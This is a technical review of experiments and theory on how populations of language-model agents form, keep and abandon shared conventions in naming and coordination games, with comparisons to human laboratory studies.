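In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that these conventions might not be emergent. They first argued that the simulation code makes agents discard other words after a match, which raises the chance of later matches on the same word whatever the model does.

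Their second point was that models may recognise the game from training data. They showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the rules resembled, what to do after a match and how play would end. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that an agent should repeat a word that had just matched. Many also predicted that play would converge on one word. A group of agents could therefore be reproducing a result from its model's training data.

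In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), the experimenters defended the memory rule as a standard part of the naming game. On leakage, they asked the models whether they were facing one player or a population, and every answer was "one player". A model that expects a single partner would not be following a memorized script for how a population agrees. If every agent kept using the first word that matched its partner's, different pairs would settle on different words and the group would never agree.

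Later experiments weaken the first objection further. In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's simulations, described in the previous section, agents dropped only the oldest interaction from memory, and many groups still settled on one letter. The second objection is harder to dismiss. Llama 3.1 nearly always repeated a word after a match and switched after a mismatch, and an agent that recognised the game might do the same. This revision rule may well come from training data. But an agent can know that coordination games converge without knowing whether to converge on Q or M, so such leakage cannot explain why groups settle on one letter more often than the other.

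Agents can sometimes agree by favouring the same position in a list of names. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the naming game with open-weight models and at first showed every agent the same ten names in the same order. When each agent instead received its own random order, groups running seven of the eight models still agreed but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and groups running the eighth no longer agreed reliably. Ashery and colleagues had reshuffled the list for each agent at every interaction, so their groups could not have agreed this way. Agreement can also depend on details unrelated to the game. In one model Bin Tareaf tested, conventions stopped forming when the prompt gave the agent's persona as a table instead of a sentence.

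### The same first choice, different winners

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (August 2026), Flint, Aiello and colleagues recorded the probability that the model would choose each word after every possible history of interactions. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have only 1,365 histories, counting the empty one. Simulated agents then drew their choices from these probabilities instead of querying the model, which made it possible to simulate very large populations. The results closely matched those of groups that queried the model directly.

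The study covers GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family. It uses eleven word pairs on which earlier work had found language models to be biased, such as "her" and "his". In groups of 24, interaction changed the agents' first preferences in three ways:

- It could amplify a preference. Llama and GPT agents already leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and their groups chose it even more often.
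- It could create one. Agents that were neutral between "African" and "White" formed groups that favoured "African".
- It could reverse one. Agents that at first preferred "straight" to "gay" formed groups that mostly settled on "gay".

Groups can also settle on opposite conventions even when their agents' first choices are nearly identical. Agents of all four models had almost the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups converged on "her" and GPT and Llama groups on "his".

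If its agents have a fixed bias towards one word, the classic naming game can reproduce the first of these effects but not the other two. A language model's bias changes with its history, so its first choice may be a poor guide to its later ones.

### How size turns a lottery into a certainty

Small groups can choose different words in different runs. GPT agents chose "African" over "White" in 59.9% of runs with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and effectively all runs with 1,000. For every model and word pair, Flint and colleagues found a size above which every population that reaches agreement chooses the same word. That size is two for Llama agents choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen agents choosing between "Black" and "White". The favored word can also change with size. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appears only in groups of six or more.

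*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) explains the effect of size with a simpler model in which nobody earns points for matching. Each agent has a probability of using each word. A speaker draws a word from its probabilities, and the listener moves its probabilities a fraction α of the way towards that word. If all agents start out undecided, the first few words are arbitrary, but listeners treat them as evidence and pass them on. The population eventually settles on one word by chance.

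In a population of *N* agents, one exchange moves the average by about α/*N*, so chance alone takes on the order of *N*²/α² exchanges to produce agreement. If listeners also lean slightly toward the word, adding *s* to its average pull, the effect of the lean accumulates to roughly *sN*/α over that many exchanges, while the random steps largely cancel. The lean therefore decides the outcome once *sN* is well above α. If α is 0.5 and *s* is 0.01, this happens somewhere above 50 agents. Tanaka observed the same effect of population size with GPT-4o agents choosing between the names "Dog" and "Cat". The winner varied between runs with eight agents, but "Cat" won every time with 800.

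Agents that gain by matching agree much faster than this model implies. In Flint's simulations of intermediate and larger groups, the typical number of rounds to agreement grows only with the logarithm of population size. Once a word has a lead, agents tend to follow the majority, which enlarges the lead, so chance matters mainly before either word is clearly ahead.

### The mean-field equation and basins of attraction

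In a very large population chance averages out, and Flint and colleagues could predict the outcome with an equation. Let *x*<sub>k</sub> be the share of agents whose memory contains history *k*, and let *P*<sub>k</sub>(*i*, *j*) be the probability that an agent with history *i* has history *k* after meeting one with history *j*. Then

d*x*<sub>k</sub>/d*t* = −*x*<sub>k</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> *x*<sub>i</sub> *x*<sub>j</sub> *P*<sub>k</sub>(*i*, *j*).

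The first term represents agents leaving history *k*, which happens continually because every interaction changes an agent's memory. The double sum adds up the meetings that produce history *k*. Each history has its own equation, and every *P*<sub>k</sub> comes from the model's recorded responses. Physicists call this a mean-field equation because each agent in effect meets the population's average.

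A simplified example shows how the equation determines which convention wins. Suppose each agent remembers only the words its last two partners used. If the words match, the agent uses that word, and if they differ, it chooses M with probability *q*. When a share *y* of agents use M, both words are M with probability *y*² and they differ with probability 2*y*(1 − *y*). The share of agents who choose M next is *y*² + 2*qy*(1 − *y*), which exceeds *y* by *y*(1 − *y*)(2*q* − 1).

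If *q* is one half, this is zero for every *y*, so only chance moves the population. If *q* is any larger, M gains at every mixture of the two words. The four percentages for Llama 3.1 in the table average about 62%. With that value of *q*, a large population would settle on M even if half or most of its agents started on Q.

A longer memory can make both words stable. If agents follow the majority of their last three partners, each word grows only when more than half the population already uses it, as with the samples of three described earlier. Each word's basin of attraction is then the set of starting points where it has a majority. Real agents start with empty memories and pass through tied histories as these fill. If agents tend to favor one word when their histories are tied, that bias can move an evenly split population into that word's basin, and majority-following then spreads the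 word through the population.

For most combinations of model and word pair, Flint and colleagues find that either only the winning word is stable, or both words are stable but a population with empty memories starts in the winner's basin of attraction. For a given combination, large populations always settle on the same word because they all start in the same basin, with empty memories and nearly the same proportions of first choices.

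### Agents with fixed neighbours

These populations are well mixed. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the same recorded responses and placed 1,000 to 100,000 agents on four networks. In the first, every agent is linked to every other. In the second, each agent has four randomly chosen neighbours. In the third and fourth, every agent has at least four neighbours and some have more, but the third has a few very well-connected agents while the fourth has hardly any.

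Forty-two of the 44 combinations of model and word pair reached agreement in every run on every network. In 40 of them, the same word won most runs on all four networks. Both exceptions involved GPT models. In well-mixed populations of 1,000, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs, and in larger ones it always won. When each agent had four neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and all of them with 100,000. "Tall" almost always beat "short" in well-mixed populations and nearly always lost when agents had four neighbours. These reversals become stronger as populations grow, whereas a fluke would fade, so the network must change which basin the population starts in.

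Sparse networks usually slow agreement. Qwen agents with four neighbours took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to agree as well-mixed ones, depending on the words. With 16 neighbours, they never took more than 1.8 times as long. GPT and Phi followed the same pattern, but Llama often did not. Local networks sped up selection in the cases described earlier in this reference, where a risk-dominant convention was displacing an established one. Here no convention is established at the start and neither word has a higher payoff, so local agreements mostly hinder each other. When Passaro and colleagues gave agents new random neighbours before every interaction, the ten slowest cases took 45% less time.

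Well-connected agents start matching their partners only slightly sooner than poorly connected ones. On the most unequal network, they typically needed more than eight times as many interactions as the least-connected agents to match their partners equally often. Experience does not help an agent much until its partners have also begun to agree.

### Populations that leave unanimous agreement

The two remaining combinations both use Llama, one with the words "young" and "old" and the other with "more" and "less". In both, small well-mixed populations agree on one word, but large ones keep using both words indefinitely. Flint and colleagues found that neither unanimous state is stable for "more" and "less". For "young" and "old", one unanimous state is unstable and the other is on the borderline between stable and unstable.

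This contradicts best-response play. If every agent remembers five successful matches on "more" and one agent then uses "less", the best reply for every other agent is still "more", so best-response play should restore unanimity.

For the unanimous state to be unstable, each stray use of "less" must lead to more than one further use on average. A single use stays in the memories of both the agent that chose the word and its partner for five interactions each, so it can affect ten later choices. If it gave each of those choices a 15% chance of being "less", it would lead to about 1.5 new uses, and the word would spread. A best responder with one stray entry among five would never use the word. Ordinary logit noise would not be enough either if the agents followed the majority strongly, because they would correct most mistakes before the word spread.

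Llama populations also abandon agreement on one option in favor of the other. When Passaro and colleagues started networked populations with everyone on "her", the agents moved to "his" without any outside pressure, and populations that started on "short" moved to "tall" on every network. Ashery and colleagues had seen Llama 3.1 groups leave their weaker letter in the same way. The payoffs make both options equilibria in all these games, but given how the agents actually respond, a large well-mixed population may have two stable conventions, one or none.

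Keeping the same neighbours can restore agreement. When each agent had four neighbours, populations choosing between "young" and "old" agreed in every run at every size. The same was true on the network where few agents had many neighbours. On the network with the most unequal numbers of neighbours, 7% of runs with 1,000 agents agreed, and none did in larger populations. For "more" and "less", only 10% of runs with 1,000 agents agreed even with four neighbours each, and none did with more agents. The benefit disappeared entirely when the simulation kept reassigning neighbours. Agents therefore need repeated contact with the same partners, not just a small number of links, but the experiment does not establish why this contact helps much more with one word pair than with the other.

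### Clusters and lasting splits

A population can also stay divided because different parts of the network settle on different words. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran their 16-agent groups on eight different networks. In four, short paths connect all agents. The other four contain groups joined by a few bridges, with agents interacting mostly within their own group. They call these networks centralised, though "clustered" describes them better here.

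The clustered networks kept more letters in use, as one would expect from Morris's condition on cohesive groups. Agents on bridges matched their partners less often than others in the same network, and agents in tightly linked neighbourhoods matched more often.

Longer memory left more letters in use on both types of network, but its effect on speed depended on the type.

| Network | Interactions remembered | Interactions until the number of letters settled | Final share of matches |
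|---|---|---|---|
| Short paths | 2 | 419 | 99.6% |
| Short paths | 10 | 615 | 85.2% |
| Clustered | 2 | 926 | 94.2% |
| Clustered | 10 | 190 | 89.1% |

With a long memory, clustered groups settled fastest because each cluster quickly fixed on its own letter. Their agents still matched in 89% of interactions, since most interactions were within a cluster. An operator who monitored only the match rate could mistake several local conventions for a single shared convention with some noise.

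Passaro's sparse networks, by contrast, nearly always reached full agreement. Their links were random, so they contained few tight clusters, and the agents chose between two words instead of ten. The agents also had up to 100,000 rounds to agree. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's had 100, so some of their splits might be metastable, meaning they would have ended in a longer run.

### What predicts the winner

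Payoffs correctly predict that most groups will agree on a word, but not which one, because they favour neither. For some Llama pairs, they also do not predict whether agreement will last.

The first choice predicts the convention better, but not reliably. Of Flint's four models, Phi came closest to the classic naming game with a fixed first-choice bias, yet even its groups departed strongly from that prediction for five of the eleven word pairs. With "straight" and "gay", Llama's first choice predicted the wrong word. With "her" and "his", the first choice did not distinguish between models whose groups settled on opposite words.

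The agents' whole measured response is the best predictor of the convention. It correctly gives the odds in small groups and the winner in large ones. Much simpler predictors are inadequate because agents respond to the order of events as well as to how many partners used each word. The two-parameter curve that De Marzo and colleagues fitted gives one probability for an even split, but in the Llama 3.1 histories shown above, that probability ranges from 16% to 94%, depending on which partner came last and what the agent itself had played. The network also affects the outcome, at least for two of the GPT pairs.

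Testing agents on every possible history is feasible only in small games. With ten words instead of two, an agent that remembers five interactions can have about 10 billion histories. An operator would have to sample the histories that agents are likely to encounter, starting with early ties. Every population in these studies consists of copies of one model, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier, so it is not yet known how a mixed population or a current model would behave.

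### Whether an outcome that never varies is a convention

If large populations always pick the same word, it is less clear that they have adopted a convention, since conventions are supposed to have alternatives. Anagnou and Salge propose three tests for what they call a norm, a category that includes the shared names studied here. Behaviour must become more uniform across the group. It must depend, now or in the past, on agents' ability to reward or penalise one another. Different groups must also be able to settle on different outcomes in repeated runs under similar conditions. If the first two tests hold but the third fails, they call the result social scaffolding, because the structure of the interaction fixes the outcome.

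They conclude that the letters in Ashery's experiment pass, though only weakly because of the collective bias, and that the words in Flint's largest populations fail. A word does not count as an alternative if no population reaches it from similar starting conditions, even if it would be stable once everyone used it.

The result of this test depends on how many times the experimenter repeats it. GPT groups of 100 chose "African" over "White" in 98.1% of runs. Ten runs would all end on "African" about 83% of the time, so a small study would probably find scaffolding where a larger one would find a norm. The classification also combines cases in which agents would keep to the losing word if everyone used it with cases in which they would not. These cases call for different responses, and the definition used in this reference separates them. An experimenter can tell them apart by starting a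 population on the losing word.

If agents that start on the losing word stay on it, both words are conventions, and the losing word loses only because of where agents usually start. An operator could then change the outcome by giving agents a different initial history. If agents drift back to the winner, as Llama agents do from "short" to "tall", the losing word is not a workable alternative for that model, even if it is an equilibrium under the game's payoffs. The operator would then have to change the model, the prompt or the payoffs.

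### Conventions that pay differently

The population experiments do not test the case that selection rules were designed for, in which one convention has a higher payoff and another is safer. Ashery and colleagues named unequal payoffs as a subject for future work, but searches have found no experiment that varies the payoffs between two pairwise conventions in a population of language-model agents. Bin Tareaf changed the naming game's payoffs, but only to reward mismatches, which gives no name an advantage over another. In the game in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, payoff dominance and risk dominance select different equilibria, but there are only two players.

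*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) has the closest design, a stag hunt for ten agents. The payoff for hunting hare is always 12, while the payoff for hunting stag is 20 if all ten agents do it and 0 otherwise. An agent should hunt stag only if it is at least 60% sure that all nine others will. If their choices are independent, it must be about 94% sure of each one.

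Payoff dominance selects stag in this game, but counting mistakes selects hare, because one mistake is enough to break up a stag hunt and nine are needed to start one. Logit choice also selects hare, because the potential is 100 lower when all hunt stag than when all hunt hare. As agents switch from hare to stag one after another, the first nine lose 12 each and the last gains 8. Success depends on the whole group at once, so the game cannot show how a convention spreads from one pair of agents to another. Agents also read in the prompt that everyone earns "far more" when the group coordinates on stag, which may push them towards it.

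One direct test would be to give a naming-game population the payoffs of the formats example. Attaching A's payoffs to the letter Q in half of the runs and to M in the other half would separate the effect of the payoffs from the model's bias towards a letter. The same design could measure that bias in payoff terms. For example, if agents followed logit choice with a bias of 0.2 towards M, the loss from leaving Q would have to be 1.5 times the loss from leaving M to cancel the bias.

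## How many committed agents it takes to overturn a convention

Researchers can measure how firmly a population holds a convention by replacing some of its members with committed agents, which use the alternative whatever the others do. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that gets the rest to switch to the alternative.

For the formats game under best response, the critical mass matches the number of mistakes counted in a stochastic stability analysis, because a committed agent is in effect a mistake that never gets corrected. In a well-mixed population of 100, overturning A takes 40 agents committed to B, and overturning B takes 60 committed to A. B, the convention selected when mistakes are rare, should therefore also be harder to displace.

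### Why a minority can be enough

Each word in the two-word naming game has an adoption threshold of 50%, so if agents knew which word everyone was using, committed agents would have to make up about half the population to overturn either convention. But agents remember only a few partners, which makes the required share considerably smaller.

Suppose each agent uses whichever word most of its last five partners used. If a share *y* of a large population uses the new word, the chance that at least three of five partners used it is

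*P*(*y*) = 10*y*³(1 − *y*)² + 5*y*⁴(1 − *y*) + *y*⁵.

With a share *f* of committed agents, the population is in balance when *y* = *f* + (1 − *f*)*P*(*y*). If *f* is 10%, the new word's share settles at about 11%, because ordinary agents rarely meet three committed ones in five interactions. If *f* is above about 16.5%, this low balance point disappears and the new word takes over. The threshold is about 11% for agents that remember three partners, and it approaches one half as memory grows.

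For people, the usual benchmark is that about 25% of a group must be committed to overturn a convention. This figure comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, a 2018 study by Damon Centola and colleagues that used a similar coordination task. Ashery and colleagues cite this result and note that theoretical estimates of the critical mass range from 10% to 40%, and that some field studies report large social or linguistic changes started by as few as 0.3% of people.

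### From one agent in 48 to two thirds of a group

Ashery and colleagues measured the critical mass in their groups of language-model agents, which chose between the letters Q and M. They filled every agent's memory with successful matches on one letter, then introduced agents committed to the other. Most groups had 24 members, and for most models the new letter had to replace the old one within 30 rounds.

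The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%. Among Llama 3 agents, one committed agent in a group of 48 was enough to overturn the weaker letter. Among Llama 2 agents, overturning the stronger letter required 16 of the 24 agents to be committed to the other one. The stronger letter is the one that groups more often settle on when they start with empty memories, and it always took more committed agents to overturn. Each agent is about 4% of a group of 24, so the percentages are coarse.

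Passaro and colleagues made finer measurements with 10,000 simulated agents, using the responses that Flint and colleagues recorded from four models for eleven word pairs. They ran 200 simulations for each share of committed agents and defined the critical mass as the smallest share that overturned the convention in at least half of its simulations. They tested both words in every pair. Below, "the favoured word" means the one that wins when well-mixed agents start with empty memories.

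| Model | Favoured word, well mixed | Other word, well mixed | Favoured word, four random neighbours | Other word, four random neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 23.7% | 0.2% | 30.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 10.2% | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 23.0% | 42.2% | 7.0% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 26.2% | 12.8% | 10.2% |

Each figure is the median share of committed agents needed to overturn the word, excluding cases where the convention collapsed without any. The search located each critical mass only to within one percentage point, so Llama's smallest values mean little more than "well under 1%".

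In well-mixed populations, overturning the favoured word took a larger committed share than overturning the less favoured one in 34 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair. The less favoured word was harder to overturn in six, and the two tied in four. On each of the three sparser networks, the favoured word was harder to overturn in 37 or 38 combinations.

For GPT and Phi, conventions were easier to overturn on sparse networks than in well-mixed populations, whichever word was established. For QwQ, this was true when the established word was the less favoured one. A likely reason is that committed agents are spread unevenly among small neighbourhoods. If 10% of agents are committed and each agent has four random neighbours, about 5% of agents have at least two committed neighbours, while in a well-mixed population everyone meets committed agents at about the same rate. Llama's favoured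 words, however, were harder to overturn on sparse networks, so tests on well-mixed populations overstate the difficulty of overturning a convention on a sparse network for some models and understate it for others.

### What the asymmetry says about selection

These results fit the logic of stochastic stability when it is applied to the agents' actual responses rather than their payoffs. The word that populations adopt is usually also the harder one to displace.

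But in the six exceptions, the word that a population usually adopts first is the easier one to overturn. This can happen because the first convention forms among agents with empty memories, while the critical mass is the number of committed agents needed to dislodge an existing consensus. A theorist who compared critical masses in these cases would expect the population to spend more of a very long run on the other word.

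Neither risk dominance nor payoff dominance distinguishes between the two words, so the asymmetry is not evidence for either criterion. The simple majority-of-five rule also gives 16.5% in both directions, so the difference must come from how the model responds to the two words.

Ashery and colleagues attribute the difference to how often agents deviate from each convention. Agents that have converged on the stronger letter soon have histories that make them unlikely to try the other one, whereas agents on the weaker letter keep trying the alternative. Bergin and Lipman's argument about mistakes depends on the same possibility, that error rates can differ between conventions. Overturning the weaker letter then takes fewer committed agents, because ordinary agents supply some of the deviations.

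These measurements also don't establish that language-model agents would hold B more firmly than A in the formats game. Best response predicts critical masses of 60% and 40%, but a model with a strong bias towards one format's name could reverse that order. The experiment proposed at the end of the previous section could test this if it included committed agents.

### Counting interactions instead of agents

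On a network where some agents have many more links than others, the critical mass also depends on which agents are committed. On the most uneven network that Passaro and colleagues tested, the median critical mass was 3% when the best-connected agents were committed, 16% when the committed agents were chosen at random and 35% when the least connected agents were committed. On a more even network, the medians were 6%, 13% and 15%. In every condition, apart from ties, the critical mass was lowest with the best-connected agents and highest with the least connected.

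Most of this difference disappears if one counts interactions instead of agents. Each interaction in these simulations takes place on a randomly chosen link, so an agent with 50 links takes part in ten times as many interactions as an agent with five. On the most uneven network, agents have 8.6 links on average, but the best-connected 2.5% have about 55. The distribution of links implies that the best-connected 3%, a random 16% and the least-connected 35% each account for roughly 16% of all participation. On the more even network, the three medians each correspond to roughly 13%.

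This suggests that well-connected agents matter mainly because others meet them more often, not because each meeting with them has more effect. However, the match is between medians, and results for individual word pairs vary widely. In seven conditions, all with poorly connected committed agents, the convention was overturned only when every agent was committed.

In De Marzo and colleagues' work on opinions, agents respond to the opinions they see, so a minority that produces more than its share of the content has disproportionate influence. An operator who wants to know how close a system is to a tipping point should therefore measure both the share of agents and the share of messages or meetings that favour each convention.

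### Conventions that need no push

In 15 of the conditions that Passaro and colleagues tested, the starting consensus collapsed with no committed agents. All 15 involve the Llama populations described in the previous section, which abandon "short" on every network and "her" on all but the well-mixed one. The count is this high because it treats each combination of network and placement as a separate condition, even though the three placements are the same experiment when there are no committed agents.

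Other conventions only just survived. For six of Llama's nine remaining word pairs, between 1 and 32 committed agents among 10,000 were enough to overturn the less favoured word on networks where some agents have more links than others. So few agents can succeed because the ordinary agents are already close to abandoning that word. The same number could not persuade a population that followed its majority closely.

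Whether an experiment finds a critical mass of zero can also depend on how long it runs. In the formats game with logit choice and a noise level of 0.625, 100 well-mixed agents on A move to B by chance after about 1,000 revisions each. An experimenter who watched for 30 revisions per agent would nearly always find that overturning A required committed agents, while one who watched for 10,000 would conclude that it required none. With 10,000 agents, chance transitions are so rare that the time limit matters much less. Critical masses from small groups are therefore comparable only if the experiments ran for equally long.

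### After the committed agents leave

A convention that committed agents bring in may not last after they leave. If it does last, the population shows hysteresis, meaning that its present state depends on its past as well as on present conditions.

De Marzo and colleagues tested this with populations of 50 ordinary agents. In one, they added 35 agents committed to "biological sex classification" over "gender self-identification", the opinion the model favours. The population switched and stayed switched after the 35 left. In another, they added 225 agents committed to "non-renewable energy" over "renewable energy". This population returned to its original opinion after the committed agents left, although they had outnumbered the ordinary agents more than four to one.

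Whether the change lasts therefore depends on whether both opinions can persist without committed agents, not on how strong the push is. The boundary formula for conformity strength β and bias *h* predicts whether they can. The first pair of opinions lies inside the boundary and the second lies outside it.

De Marzo and colleagues extend the formula to predict the critical mass itself. Let there be *z* committed agents for every ordinary one, all holding the opinion *s*, which is +1 or −1. Let *M* be the first opinion's lead among all agents, committed ones included. The ordinary agents' own lead is then *M* + *z*(*M* − *s*). Since they respond to *M*, the population is in balance when

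*M* = tanh β(*M* + *h*) + *z*(*s* − *M*).

As *z* rises, the stable balance point near the old opinion moves towards the unstable one. The population tips when the two points merge, at *z* = β[1 − tanh² β(*M* + *h*)] − 1. When *z* is zero, this condition reduces to the original boundary.

For a large population playing the formats game at a noise level of 0.625, where β is 2 and *h* is −0.2, this gives a critical mass of about 4% for overturning A and about 28% for overturning B. Under exact best response, the figures are 40% and 60%. Noise lowers A's proportionally far more because A is close to being unstable at this noise level. In either case, the population would keep the new format after the committed agents left. At a noise level of 1, only the state with most agents on B is stable, so agents committed to A could keep the others on A only by staying.

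To test the predictions, De Marzo and colleagues changed the number of committed agents in steps, from 30 on one side through zero to 30 on the other, and then back. On the gender question, the majority could be opposite at the same number of committed agents, depending on the direction of the change. Across the nine models, the observed tipping points were close to the predicted ones on average. For some pairs of opinions, fewer than one committed agent for every ten ordinary ones was enough to overturn the majority.

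The procedure may exaggerate hysteresis somewhat. After each change, agents had only about one update each to adjust before measurement began, so some of the difference between the two directions could be due to delay. Delay cannot explain all of it, because populations of the same model that started with 90% of agents on "biological sex classification" almost always stayed there.

By the same reasoning, if committed agents moved a Llama population in the naming game from "tall" to "short", it should drift back after they left. But where both conventions are stable, the rest of a population may not recover after an operator removes a group of faulty agents, so the operator may also have to reset the remaining agents' convention.

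### More than two conventions

All these measurements involve two options. Passaro and colleagues point out that when there are more than two conventions, a population can move from one equilibrium to another by an indirect route, which changes the number of committed agents required. They cite *Indirect tipping*, a September 2026 paper by Flint, Aiello and colleagues on populations of AI agents.

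The first three-format example in the section on rare mistakes contains such a route. In a population of 100, 38 agents committed to X are enough to move the others from Z to Y, but it takes 60 if they are committed to Y. An experimenter who tested only agents committed to Y would therefore overestimate how many committed agents it takes to overturn Z.

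## Human and software agents compared

Economists devised selection rules to explain how people coordinate. Each rule depends on assumptions about how agents revise their choices, how often they can revise them and how they err. Laboratory experiments show how far people depart from these assumptions. There is less evidence for software agents, and several comparisons in this section are inferences from theory.

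### How often people choose a best response

Most selection theorems assume that agents usually choose a best response to what others did recently. Three laboratory studies with paid participants found that people can come close to this. Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, analysed the choices of people in Zurich who were placed in networks of 20. Each person picked red or blue and earned one unit for every neighbour who picked the same colour, plus a bonus for picking a colour assigned to them. Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, formed populations of 20 in Hong Kong from two groups that preferred different actions. Hwang, Lim and colleagues, in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, repeatedly paired members of one population of ten with members of another. Each pair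 earned something only if both people picked the same one of five contracts.

| Study | People | Rounds | Best responses | When errors were more common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mäs and Nax | 260 | 150 | 96% | When they lost less payoff |
| Lim and Neary | 240 | 200 | 92.4% | When the best response favoured the other group |
| Hwang and colleagues | 100 | 200 | Over 90% | When the best response paid little |

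These figures partly reflect how the experiments were designed. *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions* (Mäs and Helbing, 2020) describes the Zurich experiments in full. Participants saw only what their neighbours had just chosen, not their neighbours' payoffs or the shape of the network, so nobody could copy the most successful player. People with more information might follow a different rule.

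The deterministic theory was also inaccurate, even though players chose a best response 96% of the time. In one of the Zurich networks, each player had two neighbours assigned the same colour as their own and two assigned the other. If everyone starts on their assigned colour and the bonus is 1, the payoff is 3 for staying and 2 for switching, so best response without mistakes leaves the group split forever. But all three groups soon agreed on one colour and kept it. When the bonus was 3, the payoffs were 5 for staying and 2 for switching, and all three groups remained split.

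The potential function, which equals the number of matching links plus the bonuses earned, accounts for both results. With a bonus of 1, it is 40 for the split state and 50 for a single colour. With a bonus of 3, it is 80 and 70. The groups ended in the state with the higher potential each time. The formula is only a guide here, because it assumes that players revise one at a time and these players revised simultaneously. They reached that state within 150 rounds because two errors by nearby players with the same assigned colour can set off a cascade around the ring. The logit curve that Mäs and Helbing fitted corresponds to a noise level of about 0.67, which implies an error rate of 18% when an error lowers the payoff by 1 unit and 1% when it lowers it by 3.

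Language models appear to depart from best response in a different way. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested in stag hunts mostly followed estimated payoffs, but in the query game GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 behaved as if their partner would do whatever they did. For agents that behave this way, the prediction for the formats game changes from B to A.

### What people's errors look like

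None of the three studies supports the premise that all errors are equally likely. Mäs and Nax found that players made an error less often when it reduced their payoff more, as logit choice assumes. Lim and Neary found that error rates depended on the payoff from the best response but not on the payoff from the error, which is inconsistent with logit choice.

Participants also erred more often towards their preferred action. In Lim and Neary's first game, members of the larger group erred 2.3% of the time when their preferred action was the best response and 15.8% of the time when the other action was. Some participants said afterwards that they had deviated on purpose to show they were unhappy with the current outcome. Participants erred about half the time if they had just erred, and 3% to 4% of the time if they had not.

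Mäs and Nax, by contrast, found little clustering of errors in time, though some people erred more than others. Such differences would produce some of the repetition in Lim and Neary's data, because a person who erred in one round is more likely to be one who errs often. The information participants had may matter too, since Lim and Neary's participants knew both groups' payoffs and saw how many people chose each action, which gave them more reason to think that a protest might work.

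Hwang and colleagues could identify deliberate errors more directly, because participants had several wrong contracts to choose from. In 844 of 1,012 errors, the participant asked for at least as much as the best response would have paid if matched. They also show that each combination of assumptions about errors leads to a different bargaining norm in the long run, so the direction of errors matters for selection.

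| | All errors equally likely | Costly errors rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in any direction | Each side gets the same fraction of its best possible payoff | A new "logit" solution, sensitive to each side's best possible payoff |
| Only errors that ask for more | The product of the two payoffs is as large as possible | Both sides get the same payoff |

In the last case, poorly paid agents have the least to lose by deviating, so the convention that pays the poorer side most is the hardest to leave. The observed errors fit this case best, which makes equal payoffs the most likely long-run norm of the four. The sessions were too short to test that prediction. Three of the five settled on the contract with the largest product, and only one on equal payoffs. But in three pilot sessions where participants could see both sides' payoffs, every group settled on equal payoffs within a few rounds.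 The participants probably brought that norm with them. A language model might likewise start with norms from its training data, which would let it select a convention before any revision takes place.

These human errors would change the prediction for the formats game, where everyone prefers A. Suppose 100 well-mixed agents err at the rates from Lim and Neary's first game, 2.3% on A and 15.8% on B. The chance that 60 agents err together on B is roughly 10<sup>15</sup> times the chance that 40 err together on A, so the population spends nearly all its time on A. This example is only illustrative, because the rates come from a game in which two groups wanted different outcomes, but it shows that realistic error rates can outweigh the difference between needing 40 errors and needing 60.

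Even without a direction, errors that depend only on the best response's payoff can favour either convention. Suppose each extra unit of that payoff per partner makes an error less likely by the same factor. If everyone revises at once, leaving A takes 40 errors, each made when A's payoff is 5, for a total of 200. Leaving B takes 61 errors, each made when B's payoff is 3, for a total of 183, so A is harder to leave. If agents revise one at a time, A's payoff falls with each error and its total is about 161, against 180 for B, so the population selects B. An operator who measured how often agents err, but not what their errors depend on, could not tell which of these predictions applied.

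Lim and Neary also found that errors became rarer over the 200 rounds, whereas stochastic stability assumes a fixed error rate. If errors become rare quickly enough, a population can stay wherever it is. A deployed model with fixed weights does not improve with practice in the same way, though a growing record in its prompt could have a similar effect. Even as errors became rarer, Lim and Neary's populations moved between basins of attraction 5 to 27 times per session.

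### When people choose between safe and rewarding conventions

People adopt the more rewarding convention more often than the standard theorems predict. In *Equilibrium selection in network coordination games*, Frey, Corten and Buskens (2012) had people play repeated games on networks where one convention was payoff-dominant and the other risk-dominant. Experienced participants coordinated on the payoff-dominant one. Inexperienced groups reached agreement by adjusting their choices, and the shape of the network did not affect how likely they were to reach the payoff-dominant convention. People's responses to deviations from an established convention also contradicted the claim that noise favours the risk-dominant one.

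In some settings, people's knowledge of their network seems to matter more than its shape. In *Experimental Games on Networks* (Charness, Feri and colleagues, 2014), people in networks of five or 20 chose whether to be active. In the relevant games, activity paid more when more neighbours were active. Groups of five who knew their network reached the efficient equilibrium. When participants knew only how many neighbours they had and how likely each possible network was, they found a demanding efficient equilibrium much harder to reach. Even minimal uncertainty appeared to push them towards the safer equilibrium.

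Charness and colleagues also found more efficient play on networks with more links and more clustering, and among people with more neighbours. In these games, extra links raise the payoff of the efficient equilibrium and leave that of the safe one unchanged, so their effect is not purely structural.

A software agent that knows its own partners but not who else they deal with is in the same position as the uninformed participants. If it responded as they did, telling it about the wider network would make A more likely. Under myopic best response, this information would have no effect, because an agent needs to know only what its own neighbours are doing. No experiment on language-model agents has tested which of these happens.

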